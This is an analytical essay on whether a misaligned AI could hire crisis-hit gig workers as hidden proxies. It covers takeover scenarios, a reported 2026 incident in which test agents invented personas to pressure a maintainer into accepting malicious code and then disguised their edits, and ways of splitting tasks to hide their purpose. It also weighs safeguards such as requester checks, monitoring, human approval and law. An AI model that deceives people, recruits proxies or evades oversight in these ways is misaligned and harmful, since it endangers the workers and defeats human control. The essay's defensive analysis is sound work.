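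In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems could overthrow humanity, leaving aside whether they would want to. He imagines a system that can do anything a remote worker can do. Drawing on a forecasting report, he assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The operations used in training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The company that trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

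People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky suggests that human helpers would guard against this by renting computers and buying property where the AI systems could run safely. The property would officially belong to people, so the authorities would find it hard to notice anything wrong. The AI systems might win these allies by deceiving or threatening them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well after the takeover. In a version of the story with a single escaped AI, a few allies are enough.

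These helpers are mainly human proxies, and nothing in the essay requires them to be poor. According to two of its footnotes, an AI could do some of their work itself. It could pose as a customer to rent server time, since customers rarely have to appear in person, and it could sign some contracts digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, an AI called Sable steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power and gathers helpers, including people who think Sable is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. It uses these resources to build robot factories and biological weapons labs. The review mentions North Korea as the location of a secret copy of Sable, not as a source of workers.

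On the book's companion website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* lists paying, blackmailing, tricking and asking people as ways an AI could get help. It suggests a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". Another page, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and that the story could have skipped the phase in which Sable builds up its resources. Their argument does not depend on human helpers, though including them makes the story easier to follow.

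The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten thinks the plot is needlessly dramatic, because investors will compete to build automated factories for AI anyway. He prefers a scenario in which companies gradually hand control of the economy to a misaligned AI because that makes business sense. If he is right, a misaligned AI may never need to hire anyone in secret.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that an AI agent could plan a crime and hire gig workers through platforms such as Fiverr or Upwork, telling each of them only what they need to know. He mentions a RentAHuman listing for someone to survey the quality of a high school in Haiti, but doesn't base any argument on it. Anyone who wanted such a survey would have to hire someone there, whether their motives were good or bad.

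None of these works singles out people in poor or collapsed countries. The idea that a misaligned AI would benefit particularly from crisis-hit workers goes beyond the takeover arguments and needs its own evidence.

### Money, workers and tasks

A misaligned AI could gain from crisis-hit workers only if it had money, could reach them, and could hide what it is. It would also have to need something they can do and get results it can rely on.

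In the documented cases where AI agents have held money, people gave it to them. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to truth_terminal, a bot created by Andy Ayrey. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* reports that the bot planned to spend it on computing and upgrades, and to "pay some humans to help me out". Andon Labs gave its shop manager, Luna, $100,000. Krook notes that an agent hiring through a platform needs a user to supply card details or a login. A misaligned AI would need money that nobody was watching closely. It could steal a fortune, as Sable does, but an agent with an ordinary business budget might also be able to misspend a few hundred dollars, enough to pay for many small errands, before anyone checked.

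Reaching workers is much easier. An agent can already post a job through RentAHuman, which has had plenty of applicants, and Venezuelan annotators could quickly spread word of it in their group chats. It is less clear that agents can recruit well, since they have performed poorly on Upwork. It is also unclear whether many workers on the new marketplaces live in crisis-hit countries.

A misaligned AI might struggle to find useful tasks for crisis-hit workers. Most of their paid online work is labelling, transcribing, translating or writing. An AI that could do everything a remote worker can, as Karnofsky assumes, could do most of this itself. A weaker AI might need their help, but it would also be less able to run a secret workforce. The remaining reasons to hire these workers are physical errands, which someone has to do in person, and the use of their names, accounts or legal standing.

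AI agents' main weakness is reliability. Zhu and Cai found evidence that agents can use more tools and work in more settings, but weaker evidence that they finish tasks dependably, recover from mistakes or have their work independently verified. They cite customer-service tests in which agents that sometimes succeeded did much worse when they had to succeed every time.

Small failure rates add up quickly in a plan with many parts. If a plan needs ten errands and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 35 per cent. The AI can repeat a failed errand, but only if it detects the failure. Where it has no camera, its only evidence may be the worker's report and a photograph.

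### Agents that invented people to put pressure on a maintainer

A misaligned AI that needs to hide can easily do so from the worker. An annotator who sees only a client ID cannot tell whether the client is a company or an AI, even if nobody lies to her. The AI also has to avoid notice by the platform, the payment firm and its own developer or operator, who can see much more.

An incident in July 2026 is the best evidence so far on this point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could solve cyber security challenges on simulated networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5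 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

These figures imply that Mythos 5 did something unsanctioned in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. That is not a good estimate of how often it would happen again, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. That agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and reused.

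In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used their accounts to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

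The agent therefore tried to get a person to do something it could not do itself, though it had no instructions to deceive anyone. The agent came up with the idea of trying to influence the maintainer, whereas in the TaskRabbit test a researcher had suggested going back to the worker.

The case is still quite different from one of a misaligned AI with secret ambitions, because the agent was trying to solve the challenge AISI had set, though by means AISI did not intend. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, it is also unclear how far the model recognised that the people were real.

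The incident is mixed evidence about concealment. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had been watching the agents in real time. AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of finding out.

The incident is weak evidence that a misaligned AI would turn to people in economic trouble. The agent needed the maintainer because the maintainer had authority over the code. It also invented its proxies instead of hiring people. Real people would have been more useful if the site had checked identity documents, but the agent could open accounts without any.

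### What crisis-hit workers could offer

Crisis-hit workers would plausibly be attractive to any hidden employer. Economic collapse brings large numbers of them online, many with degrees, and they work for pay that few people elsewhere would consider.

They also have little legal protection, as the Venezuelans in dispute with Scale AI found. This might help a misaligned AI because workers who have nobody to complain to can't report a suspicious job either. Their inability to sue for wages may matter less, since an AI with money to spend would gain little by cheating them.

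Some crisis-hit workers already share or sell verified accounts so that people without the right documents can get work. An AI that needed a human identity could find these accounts useful, but only if the bank, landlord or platform it was dealing with accepted that identity. Many of them treat customers from Venezuela or Syria with more suspicion than customers from the United States, because of sanctions and fear of fraud. North Korean IT workers, who also needed someone else's identity, used people in the United States.

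Karnofsky also imagines AI systems striking a deal with a government to protect a piece of territory. A bankrupt government might be easier to win over than a rich one, but officials, not ordinary people looking for work, would decide whether to accept.

### What cheap labour is worth to a rich employer

The importance of low pay depends on what the job is worth to the AI and how often the worker can finish it. Suppose a finished job is worth V dollars to the AI, the worker finishes it with probability p, and the AI pays w dollars whether or not the job succeeds. On average the AI gains:

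p × V − w

In an invented example, a worker in a collapsed economy charges $10 and finishes the job 60 per cent of the time, while a worker elsewhere charges $100 and finishes it 80 per cent of the time. The first worker finishes less often because of power cuts and blocked payments, not carelessness.

| Value of a finished job to the AI | Average gain from the $10 worker | Average gain from the $100 worker |
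|---|---|---|
| $50 | $20 | −$60 |
| $450 | $260 | $260 |
| $10,000 | $5,990 | $7,900 |

The cheaper worker is the better choice only for jobs worth less than $450. On a $10,000 job, one extra percentage point of reliability is worth more than the $90 saved by hiring the cheaper worker. Many crisis-hit workers are as dependable as anyone else. If both workers finish equally often, the cheaper one is always the better choice, but the AI still saves only $90 on a $10,000 job.

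Low pay therefore matters most to an AI that is short of money or wants many small jobs done. The $50,000 that Andreessen gave to truth_terminal would pay for 5,000 jobs at $10 each, but only 500 at $100. An AI in that position could have many photographs taken, but it is harder to see how that would lead to the takeovers in these stories, where the AI systems soon have far more money than they need for wages.

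Location is a bigger obstacle than reliability. The helpers who matter most in these stories control something specific, such as a lab, a company or a large amount of computing power, and they are unlikely to be in Caracas or Aleppo. An AI that wanted access to a biology lab would need help from someone who works there, and that person probably has a salary. Money troubles could still make such a person easier to bribe, but that is true in any country and has little to do with a national economic collapse.

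People who are fond of an AI may also be more useful to it than people who need its money. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a chatbot known for flattering its users, many of them demanded it back. If Anyone Builds It points out that this happened without the model trying to build a following.

Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a British man with a mental illness who told a companion chatbot called Sarai in December 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. It answered that this was "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. He took a crossbow into the grounds of a royal residence, where police arrested him, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. The case shows that somebody may act on a chatbot's encouragement without any promise of payment. It doesn't show that an AI can recruit an assassin, because Chail brought the plan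 to the chatbot.

### When every part of the job looks harmless

A hidden employer can divide a project so that no worker sees anything alarming, much as Premise proposed with its bus-stop counts. Krook expects AI agents to do the same.

If dividing a project into small tasks hides its purpose, a worker's desperation makes almost no difference to whether she discovers it, because checking would reveal almost nothing. A comfortable student in Toronto who photographs a building for $20 learns no more about the purpose than a Syrian refugee who does it for $2.

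Desperation could still affect how many people apply and how little pay they will accept. It might also make people more willing to take jobs that are odd but not alarming. Someone who needs the money may do a pointless errand that a worker with other income would turn down as strange. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Some jobs are hard to divide. A worker who sends a photograph is then finished, but a person whose name is on a lease or bank account remains connected to whatever happens there, and may receive letters about it and eventually perhaps a visit from the police. Hardship probably matters more for these jobs, because people with good alternatives can refuse a lasting risk that others feel obliged to take. Krook argues that a worker's criminal liability probably depends on what the worker knew, which ought to protect people whom an AI has misled. They may still face charges,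 as a Thai survivor of a scam compound did.

Dividing the work also creates more of it for the employer, who has to design the pieces, notice which ones have failed and fit the rest together. Each extra piece is also one more that can fail. A plan may need many more workers if every part has to look innocent than if one informed accomplice could carry it out.

### An AI that recruits openly

An AI can hire people without pretending to be human. In *Import AI 443*, a newsletter dated 2 February 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and asked what would happen when agents began to post paid tasks for humans (Clark, 2026). RentAHuman had launched the day before. People have since worked for Luna knowing that it was an AI, and truth_terminal publicly announced that it wanted to pay human helpers.

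An AI that recruits openly doesn't have to maintain a false identity, which the agent in AISI's test failed to do. But a worker who knows that the requester is an AI still knows very little about the job. An honest shopkeeping agent and a misaligned one could both ask for a photograph of a street. A misaligned AI would have more reason to hide the job's purpose than anything else, and it could do so while being open about being an AI.

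Outsiders are also more likely to notice open recruitment than private requests. Mehta and Deshkumar could download and study RentAHuman's postings because they were public. An agent that asked an acquaintance for help in a private chat would leave no public record. Recruiting openly would be even riskier for an AI that admitted to dangerous goals, because its developer might see the advert and shut it down.

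Hardship also plays a different role if an AI is frank about what it is and what it wants, because the worker then has nothing left to check. Hardship would matter only if it made people accept a job they already understood, as the man who went to Shwe Kokko did. Karnofsky's AI systems, which sincerely promise good treatment later, would be relying on people who accept such work knowingly. A safe place in a new order might appeal to an ambitious executive just as much as to somebody who has lost everything in the old one.

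### What already limits human employers

A sceptic can reply that criminals and governments have hired strangers for jobs like these for years without AI. They have money, they know how to deceive people, and many of the people they approach are in trouble. Even so, much of the sabotage attributed to Russia did little damage, and the police caught many of the people who carried it out. In South-East Asia, gangs hold workers behind guarded walls. They may do so partly to avoid paying wages, but it also suggests that they do not expect low-paid remote workers to defraud people reliably.

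Human employers struggle to coordinate so many strangers, and AI might ease that problem. A criminal with 500 errand-runners cannot answer all their questions, but an AI that can run many copies of itself could give each worker a manager available at all hours. The agents in AISI's test had started leaving one another offers to collaborate. Having more managers does not always improve management, though, as the staff of Mona's café found.

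Exposure is a harder problem because the risk grows with the number of people involved. If each worker independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving the operation away, the chance that nobody does is 37 per cent with 100 workers and less than 1 per cent with 500. Dividing the work reduces the risk, since a worker who has only photographed a door has little to report. But people talk to one another, and platforms keep records that connect jobs the workers think are unrelated.

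A government can survive exposure more easily than most AI systems could. When an arsonist hired by Russia is caught, Russia loses one recruit and denies involvement. An AI that its developer can still switch off might lose everything after one mistake, so it has good reason to involve as few people as possible until it has somewhere safe to run. This is a reason not to hire a large, low-paid workforce early on, even though that is when the AI has the least money and low wages would help it most.

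Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but thinks people might not act on them in time. He compares a takeover to a civil war, where fighting can spread quickly once rebels see a chance of success. In July 2026 the warning led to action within an hour because the agents were running on AISI's own machines, where its staff could turn them off. A maintainer who rejects suspicious code from an AI on an unknown server can close its account but cannot stop it from opening another.

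## Checks on employers that do not depend on the worker

A worker who sees only a task description cannot be the main safeguard against a harmful employer, because the harm often comes from how the employer combines the answers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes a hypothetical AI agent that works out someone's daily routine by asking several strangers to observe one small thing each, such as when that person leaves a building in the morning.

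Other parties can see more than the worker can. A platform can compare all the tasks that one account posts, and a payment firm can see whose money pays for them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company running an AI agent can generally see everything the agent produces, while a website the agent uses sees only what the agent does there.

Checking is also cheaper for these parties. If a check costs $8 and a posting has places for 500 workers, the platform can check the employer once for less than 2 cents a worker.

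### Identity checks on requesters

Platforms and payment firms already make workers prove who they are, and they could check requesters the same way. One RentAHuman account posted 20 jobs under three names. An identity check on requesters would have traced the account to one person or company, and an unpaid worker would have known whom to pursue. Without such a check, this is unclear, because an AI agent has no legal identity and the worker's contract might be with its developer, the account holder or the platform.

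The check has to establish something useful. RentAHuman had a "certified" badge, but Mehta and Deshkumar found it on several of the problematic postings.

Identity checks would have hindered several of the hidden employers in earlier cases. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test could not easily have invented people to support its code if the site had asked for identity documents. Scam-compound recruiters would have found it harder to advertise jobs at nonexistent companies, though a check on adverts would not have stopped a captive from recommending the job to a friend.

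But a requester can pass an identity check and still hide the purpose of the work. Premise had contracts with its customers, and the two facial recognition companies on Toloka posted under their own names. A requester could also use someone else's identity, since workers already trade verified accounts.

When the employer is an AI agent, the check identifies the account's owner, who may be honest and unaware of what the agent is doing. The check would have given the platform someone to ask about the jobs the "Cursor Agent" account posted, but it would not have stopped the account from posting them.

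Chan and colleagues go further and suggest identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring of what agents do, and logs that investigators can read later. Real-time monitoring might have shortened the three days the AI Security Institute took to notice its agents' behaviour. These measures work best when a company runs the agent for its users. They are harder to apply to someone running an agent independently, and all of them could reduce privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the data. Chan and colleagues therefore call for more study before anyone adopts them.

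### Telling workers that the requester is an AI

Mehta and Deshkumar want RentAHuman to replace its near-universal "human" label with accurate labels that also show whether a posting came through the website, the API or MCP. RentAHuman can itself record the channel, so that part of the label would not depend on the requester's honesty.

Such a label would have marked 99 postings as coming through channels built for software, but it would not have shown how many of them an AI had decided to post. It also would not have helped the TaskRabbit worker who asked whether "Mary" was a robot. A researcher was operating the website on GPT-4's behalf, so the label would have correctly shown that the job came from the website.

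Requiring AI employers to disclose that they are AIs would not expose most of the hidden employers in this subject, because they were people. Even when the requester is an AI, workers may learn more from the name of the person or company behind it. The staff at Andon Market knew that their manager was an AI, but a contract with Andon Labs protected their wages.

### Screening the tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple rules could pick out abusive postings. They wrote seven rules, based on keywords and thresholds, and applied them to all 303 postings. Some postings broke more than one rule.

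| What the rule looks for | Postings flagged | Counted as abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 4 |
| Payment or contact outside the platform | 18 | 18 |
| Help with login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Paid social media follows | 5 | 5 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 51 |

The keyword rules flagged 52 postings with one false positive, and they caught every posting the researchers had judged abusive. These results almost certainly overstate how well the rules would work on new postings.

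The main reason is that the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same postings. They say this order prevented circularity, and it did keep the rules from influencing the first round of labels. But it also let them fit the rules to answers they already knew. In a fair test, they would fix the rules first and then apply them to postings nobody had labelled.

Two smaller choices also improved the score. The researchers confirmed two borderline postings as abusive after the rules had caught them. Without those two, the rules would have had 49 correct flags and three false positives. The researchers also did not count obvious tests and spam as false positives, although a moderator would still have to deal with them.

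The count of 51 is doubtful. The six classes of abuse in the study add up to 35, but they may cover only 33 different postings because two postings belong to two classes each. At least 16 of the 51 therefore have no stated class. Some of these must come from the rule about many places at a low price, because that rule caught 34 supposedly abusive postings and at most 30 of the classified ones could have offered more than one place. If all 16 were harmless, only about two thirds of the flags would have been correct.

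Even a very low false positive rate can produce many false flags on a larger site. One mistake among the 252 or so harmless postings is a rate of 0.4 per cent. At that rate, on a platform with 100,000 postings, 1,000 of them abusive, the rules would wrongly flag about 390 harmless postings. If they caught half of the abusive ones, they would raise nearly four false flags for every five correct ones.

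The rules seem best suited to crude jobs, such as opening email accounts in bulk or attending interviews as somebody else. None is designed to detect reconnaissance, the study's largest class, so they must have caught those 12 postings through some other feature, perhaps an outside address for sending results. A plain request to photograph a field would probably get through, as it would have on Premise. The rules would not have covered the sabotage recruiters who used private messages.

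The company that refused weapons work for its Syrian annotators showed that a person who vets whole projects can do better, but only if the client describes the project honestly. A platform could also review everything one account has requested, which would help it detect divided errands like those in the lawyer's example. Any one platform would find it harder to catch an agent that spread the errands across several.

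Mehta and Deshkumar's most promising proposal for dealing with a misaligned AI is to have the software that connects agents to outside tools require a person's approval before an agent uses a marketplace for high-risk tasks. If this requirement had covered all hiring, the developer behind "Cursor Agent" would have had to approve its seven jobs or would have discovered that it was trying to post them.

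Krook doubts that human approval can work in general, because agents make too many decisions for anyone to review and it is often unclear which ones matter. People who supervise automated systems also come to rely on them. These are good objections to reviewing every email an agent sends, but they are weaker against reviewing each attempt to hire somebody, because such attempts are easy to identify and, for most agents, presumably rare. An agent that had escaped its operator's control could still avoid the approval step by using other software.

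### Checks by payment firms

The JURIST commentary reports that RentAHuman now settles payments through card and bank transfers, so a financial company has a chance to find out who is paying. The company could link several requester names to one card, or refuse a payer who fails a know-your-customer check. The debit card that ARC Evals gave GPT-4 could have led back to the researchers, unlike the name "Mary Brown".

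A payment firm sees less of the work than a platform does. Small payments to hundreds of people might come from a hidden employer splitting up a harmful project, but they might equally come from an annotation company paying its workers. The few hundred euros that many sabotage recruits received would not stand out either.

Some employers avoid these checks. Requesters gave the price in cryptocurrency in 13 of the 303 RentAHuman postings. Scam gangs moved money through the accounts of their victims, who were real people and had passed the checks. The agent in the AI Security Institute's test paid nobody, so there was no payment to check.

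### The law in December 2026

Three recent sets of rules are relevant to this kind of work. None requires requesters to tell workers what a task is for, a disclosure the Syrian annotators in Miceli's workshop had wanted.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Does it reach requesters? | Does it reach AI agents that hire? | Does it reach workers outside Europe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Past its deadline, with many national laws missing | Its main duties fall on platforms | Unclear | No, the work must take place in the EU |
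| EU AI Act's disclosure duty | Start date was August 2026 | It falls on the AI's provider | Probably, if the agent deals directly with people | Only indirectly |
| ILO Convention 193 | Adopted but not in force | Its duties concern platforms and intermediaries | Only through rules on platforms' automated systems | Yes, in countries that ratify it |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, presumes that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform can try to prove otherwise. It must also tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and only a human may decide to suspend an account. That last rule would have been useful to Fuentes, who lost her Appen account through an administrative error, but the directive does not cover work done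 in Colombia, where she was working.

The Directive applies to work done in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere. It could therefore help a Syrian refugee working in Sofia but not a Venezuelan working in Caracas, even for a German client. It is unclear how the rules on automated systems apply when a client uses its own AI agent to choose workers through the platform. The definition covers systems that affect recruitment and does not specify who must own them. However, the platform has the duty to inform workers, and it may not know that the client is using an agent.

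EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but most workers in the EU do not yet have all the Directive's rights in national law.

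Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. It seems to cover an AI agent that interviews an applicant by phone, but it is less certain whether posting an advert through an API counts as direct interaction.

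The EU AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI falls on the system's provider, so it does not oblige an ordinary requester to reveal anything else about the job. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU, and a worker in Caracas might benefit if such a company used the same design everywhere. That benefit is not guaranteed if a system serves only customers outside Europe. A misaligned AI that lies about being human would defeat the rule's purpose, although a regulator could still ask its provider how that happened.

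Convention 193 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets labour standards, is the only one of the three checks that could directly cover workers in Venezuela or Syria. The ILO's conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) confirms that it covers online work such as data labelling.

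The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments that ratify it to make platforms explain pay, deductions and the use of automated systems. Governments must also protect migrants and refugees from abuse when platforms recruit them. Workers gain a right to leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger, which would help a Premise contributor near a military checkpoint. But governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a platform might use that requirement to keep its clients' names secret.

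The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it enters into force a year after the second ratification, so it cannot apply before June 2027. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) reports that the US and New Zealand governments voted against it, while the UK and India abstained. The Convention guarantees the minimum wage to employees, but governments need only consider it for everyone else, which would leave out many annotators. The article describes the guarantee more broadly, saying that it applies whatever a worker's employment status.

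### Who is liable for an unwitting worker's part in a crime

Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* deals mainly with UK law, under which a person who helps without knowing about the crime is an "innocent agent". In an old case that Krook retells, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing about the poison, gave it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not.

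If a person tells an AI agent to arrange a crime and the agent hires an unwitting worker, the same reasoning makes the person guilty. The reasoning fails if the agent arranged the crime without being told to, because the user did not intend the crime, the developer may not have foreseen it, and a court cannot convict software. Krook calls this a responsibility gap.

To show how wide the liability gap is, Krook considers the user, the agent, the developer and the worker in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 results, liability is clear in one, depends on what somebody knew or intended in ten, and is absent or very unlikely in nine. The results show where the law is uncertain, but not how often anyone would escape punishment, because some scenarios may be far more common than others.

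A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty through wilful ignorance. A worker who asks and believes a false answer is in a better position, because a mistaken belief that the activity is legal can be a defence. But Krook notes that if the user has hidden behind a shell company or a false connection, the worker may be the only person the police can identify.

A user who plans one crime is not liable for a larger one of the same kind merely because he foresaw it as possible. Krook's account of users suggests that he can be, but its supporting case dates from 1985, and the UK Supreme Court rejected that case's rule in 2016, in *R v Jogee*. Foresight is now only evidence of intention.

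Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable, without proof of intent or negligence, where a risk is common knowledge. Workers might also acquire a duty to take reasonable care when an AI hires them. That duty would make sense for someone who agrees to receive a huge, unexplained transfer of money. But a worker asked to photograph a shop would face worse consequences for being wrong about the employer, without any easier way to check who the employer is. The worker could avoid the risk only by turning down the job, which is hardest for people with no other income.

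The case for holding users and developers strictly liable is stronger, because they can limit an agent's access to money and marketplaces. Krook compares users to keepers of dangerous animals, who can be liable under a 1971 British law for harm the animals cause. The comparison works less well if the agent had never behaved dangerously before. UK law may also be of little help to a worker in Caracas, because Venezuelan prosecutors would apply their own law.

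### When checks shut people out

In the JURIST commentary, a lawyer describes trying to join RentAHuman from Iran and learning during registration that its jobs were not available there. The site cited no law. The lawyer argues that automated compliance systems often block far more than sanctions require, and that people in sanctioned countries are among those who most need work from abroad. One registration cannot show how common such bans are, but the Syrian refugees who could not use PayPal or Payoneer faced a similar barrier.

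A country ban can also make the remaining employers more dangerous. In the earlier model, a worker who loses most of her other income may stop checking employers. A ban that takes away her other work can therefore make her less careful when she applies to employers that ignore the ban.

Some workers rent an account from someone in an approved country. The platform's records then name the wrong person, and the worker depends on the account's owner to pass on the money. Because the platform checks who is doing the work, both of them have a reason to hide the arrangement.

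Most of this harm comes from checks and bans on workers. Platforms could check requesters much more strictly without asking a Venezuelan annotator for another document. Some small clients might give up, leaving workers with fewer jobs, and a business in Aleppo might have trouble proving its identity. But a platform that can run only one kind of check should start with the requester, who chooses the task and knows what it is for. Where sanctions allow, the platform could also let workers with incomplete papers do low-risk tasks up to an earnings limit.

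Governments and aid agencies could instead improve what workers can fall back on if they refuse a job. This can help even when nobody can trace the employer, because a worker with a decent alternative can turn down a job that seems too risky. Disclosure does not help workers do this if the employer lies successfully.

Legal work and cash aid would have different effects. Suppose a worker can earn $10 elsewhere and a hidden employer offers $200. If she gets a legal job that pays $150 and takes up the same hours, refusing the offer costs her $50 instead of $190. If she gets $150 in aid that she can keep either way, refusing still costs her $190, but the aid helps because she needs the extra money less. The offer would roughly double her income instead of multiplying it by 20. Aid might also give her savings to fall back on if a job goes wrong, and in the model those savings reduce her reason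 to check.

There is little evidence for either policy. The Liberian employment study concerns men who might fight for pay, and nobody seems to have tested whether aid or legal work makes people more careful about online employers. A hidden employer with plenty of money could also raise its offer to compete with aid or legal work, though unusually high pay may make workers suspicious. Neither policy would affect an American who hosts a computer for a stranger.

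Cash aid for a whole population is far more expensive than a check on requesters, but people in a collapsed economy need money for food and rent whether or not an AI tries to hire them. Changing the rules on work can cost a government less than cash aid. Lebanon could have let the interior designer on Al Hammada's team there work in her own profession without spending anything on aid, although Lebanese designers might have objected to the competition.
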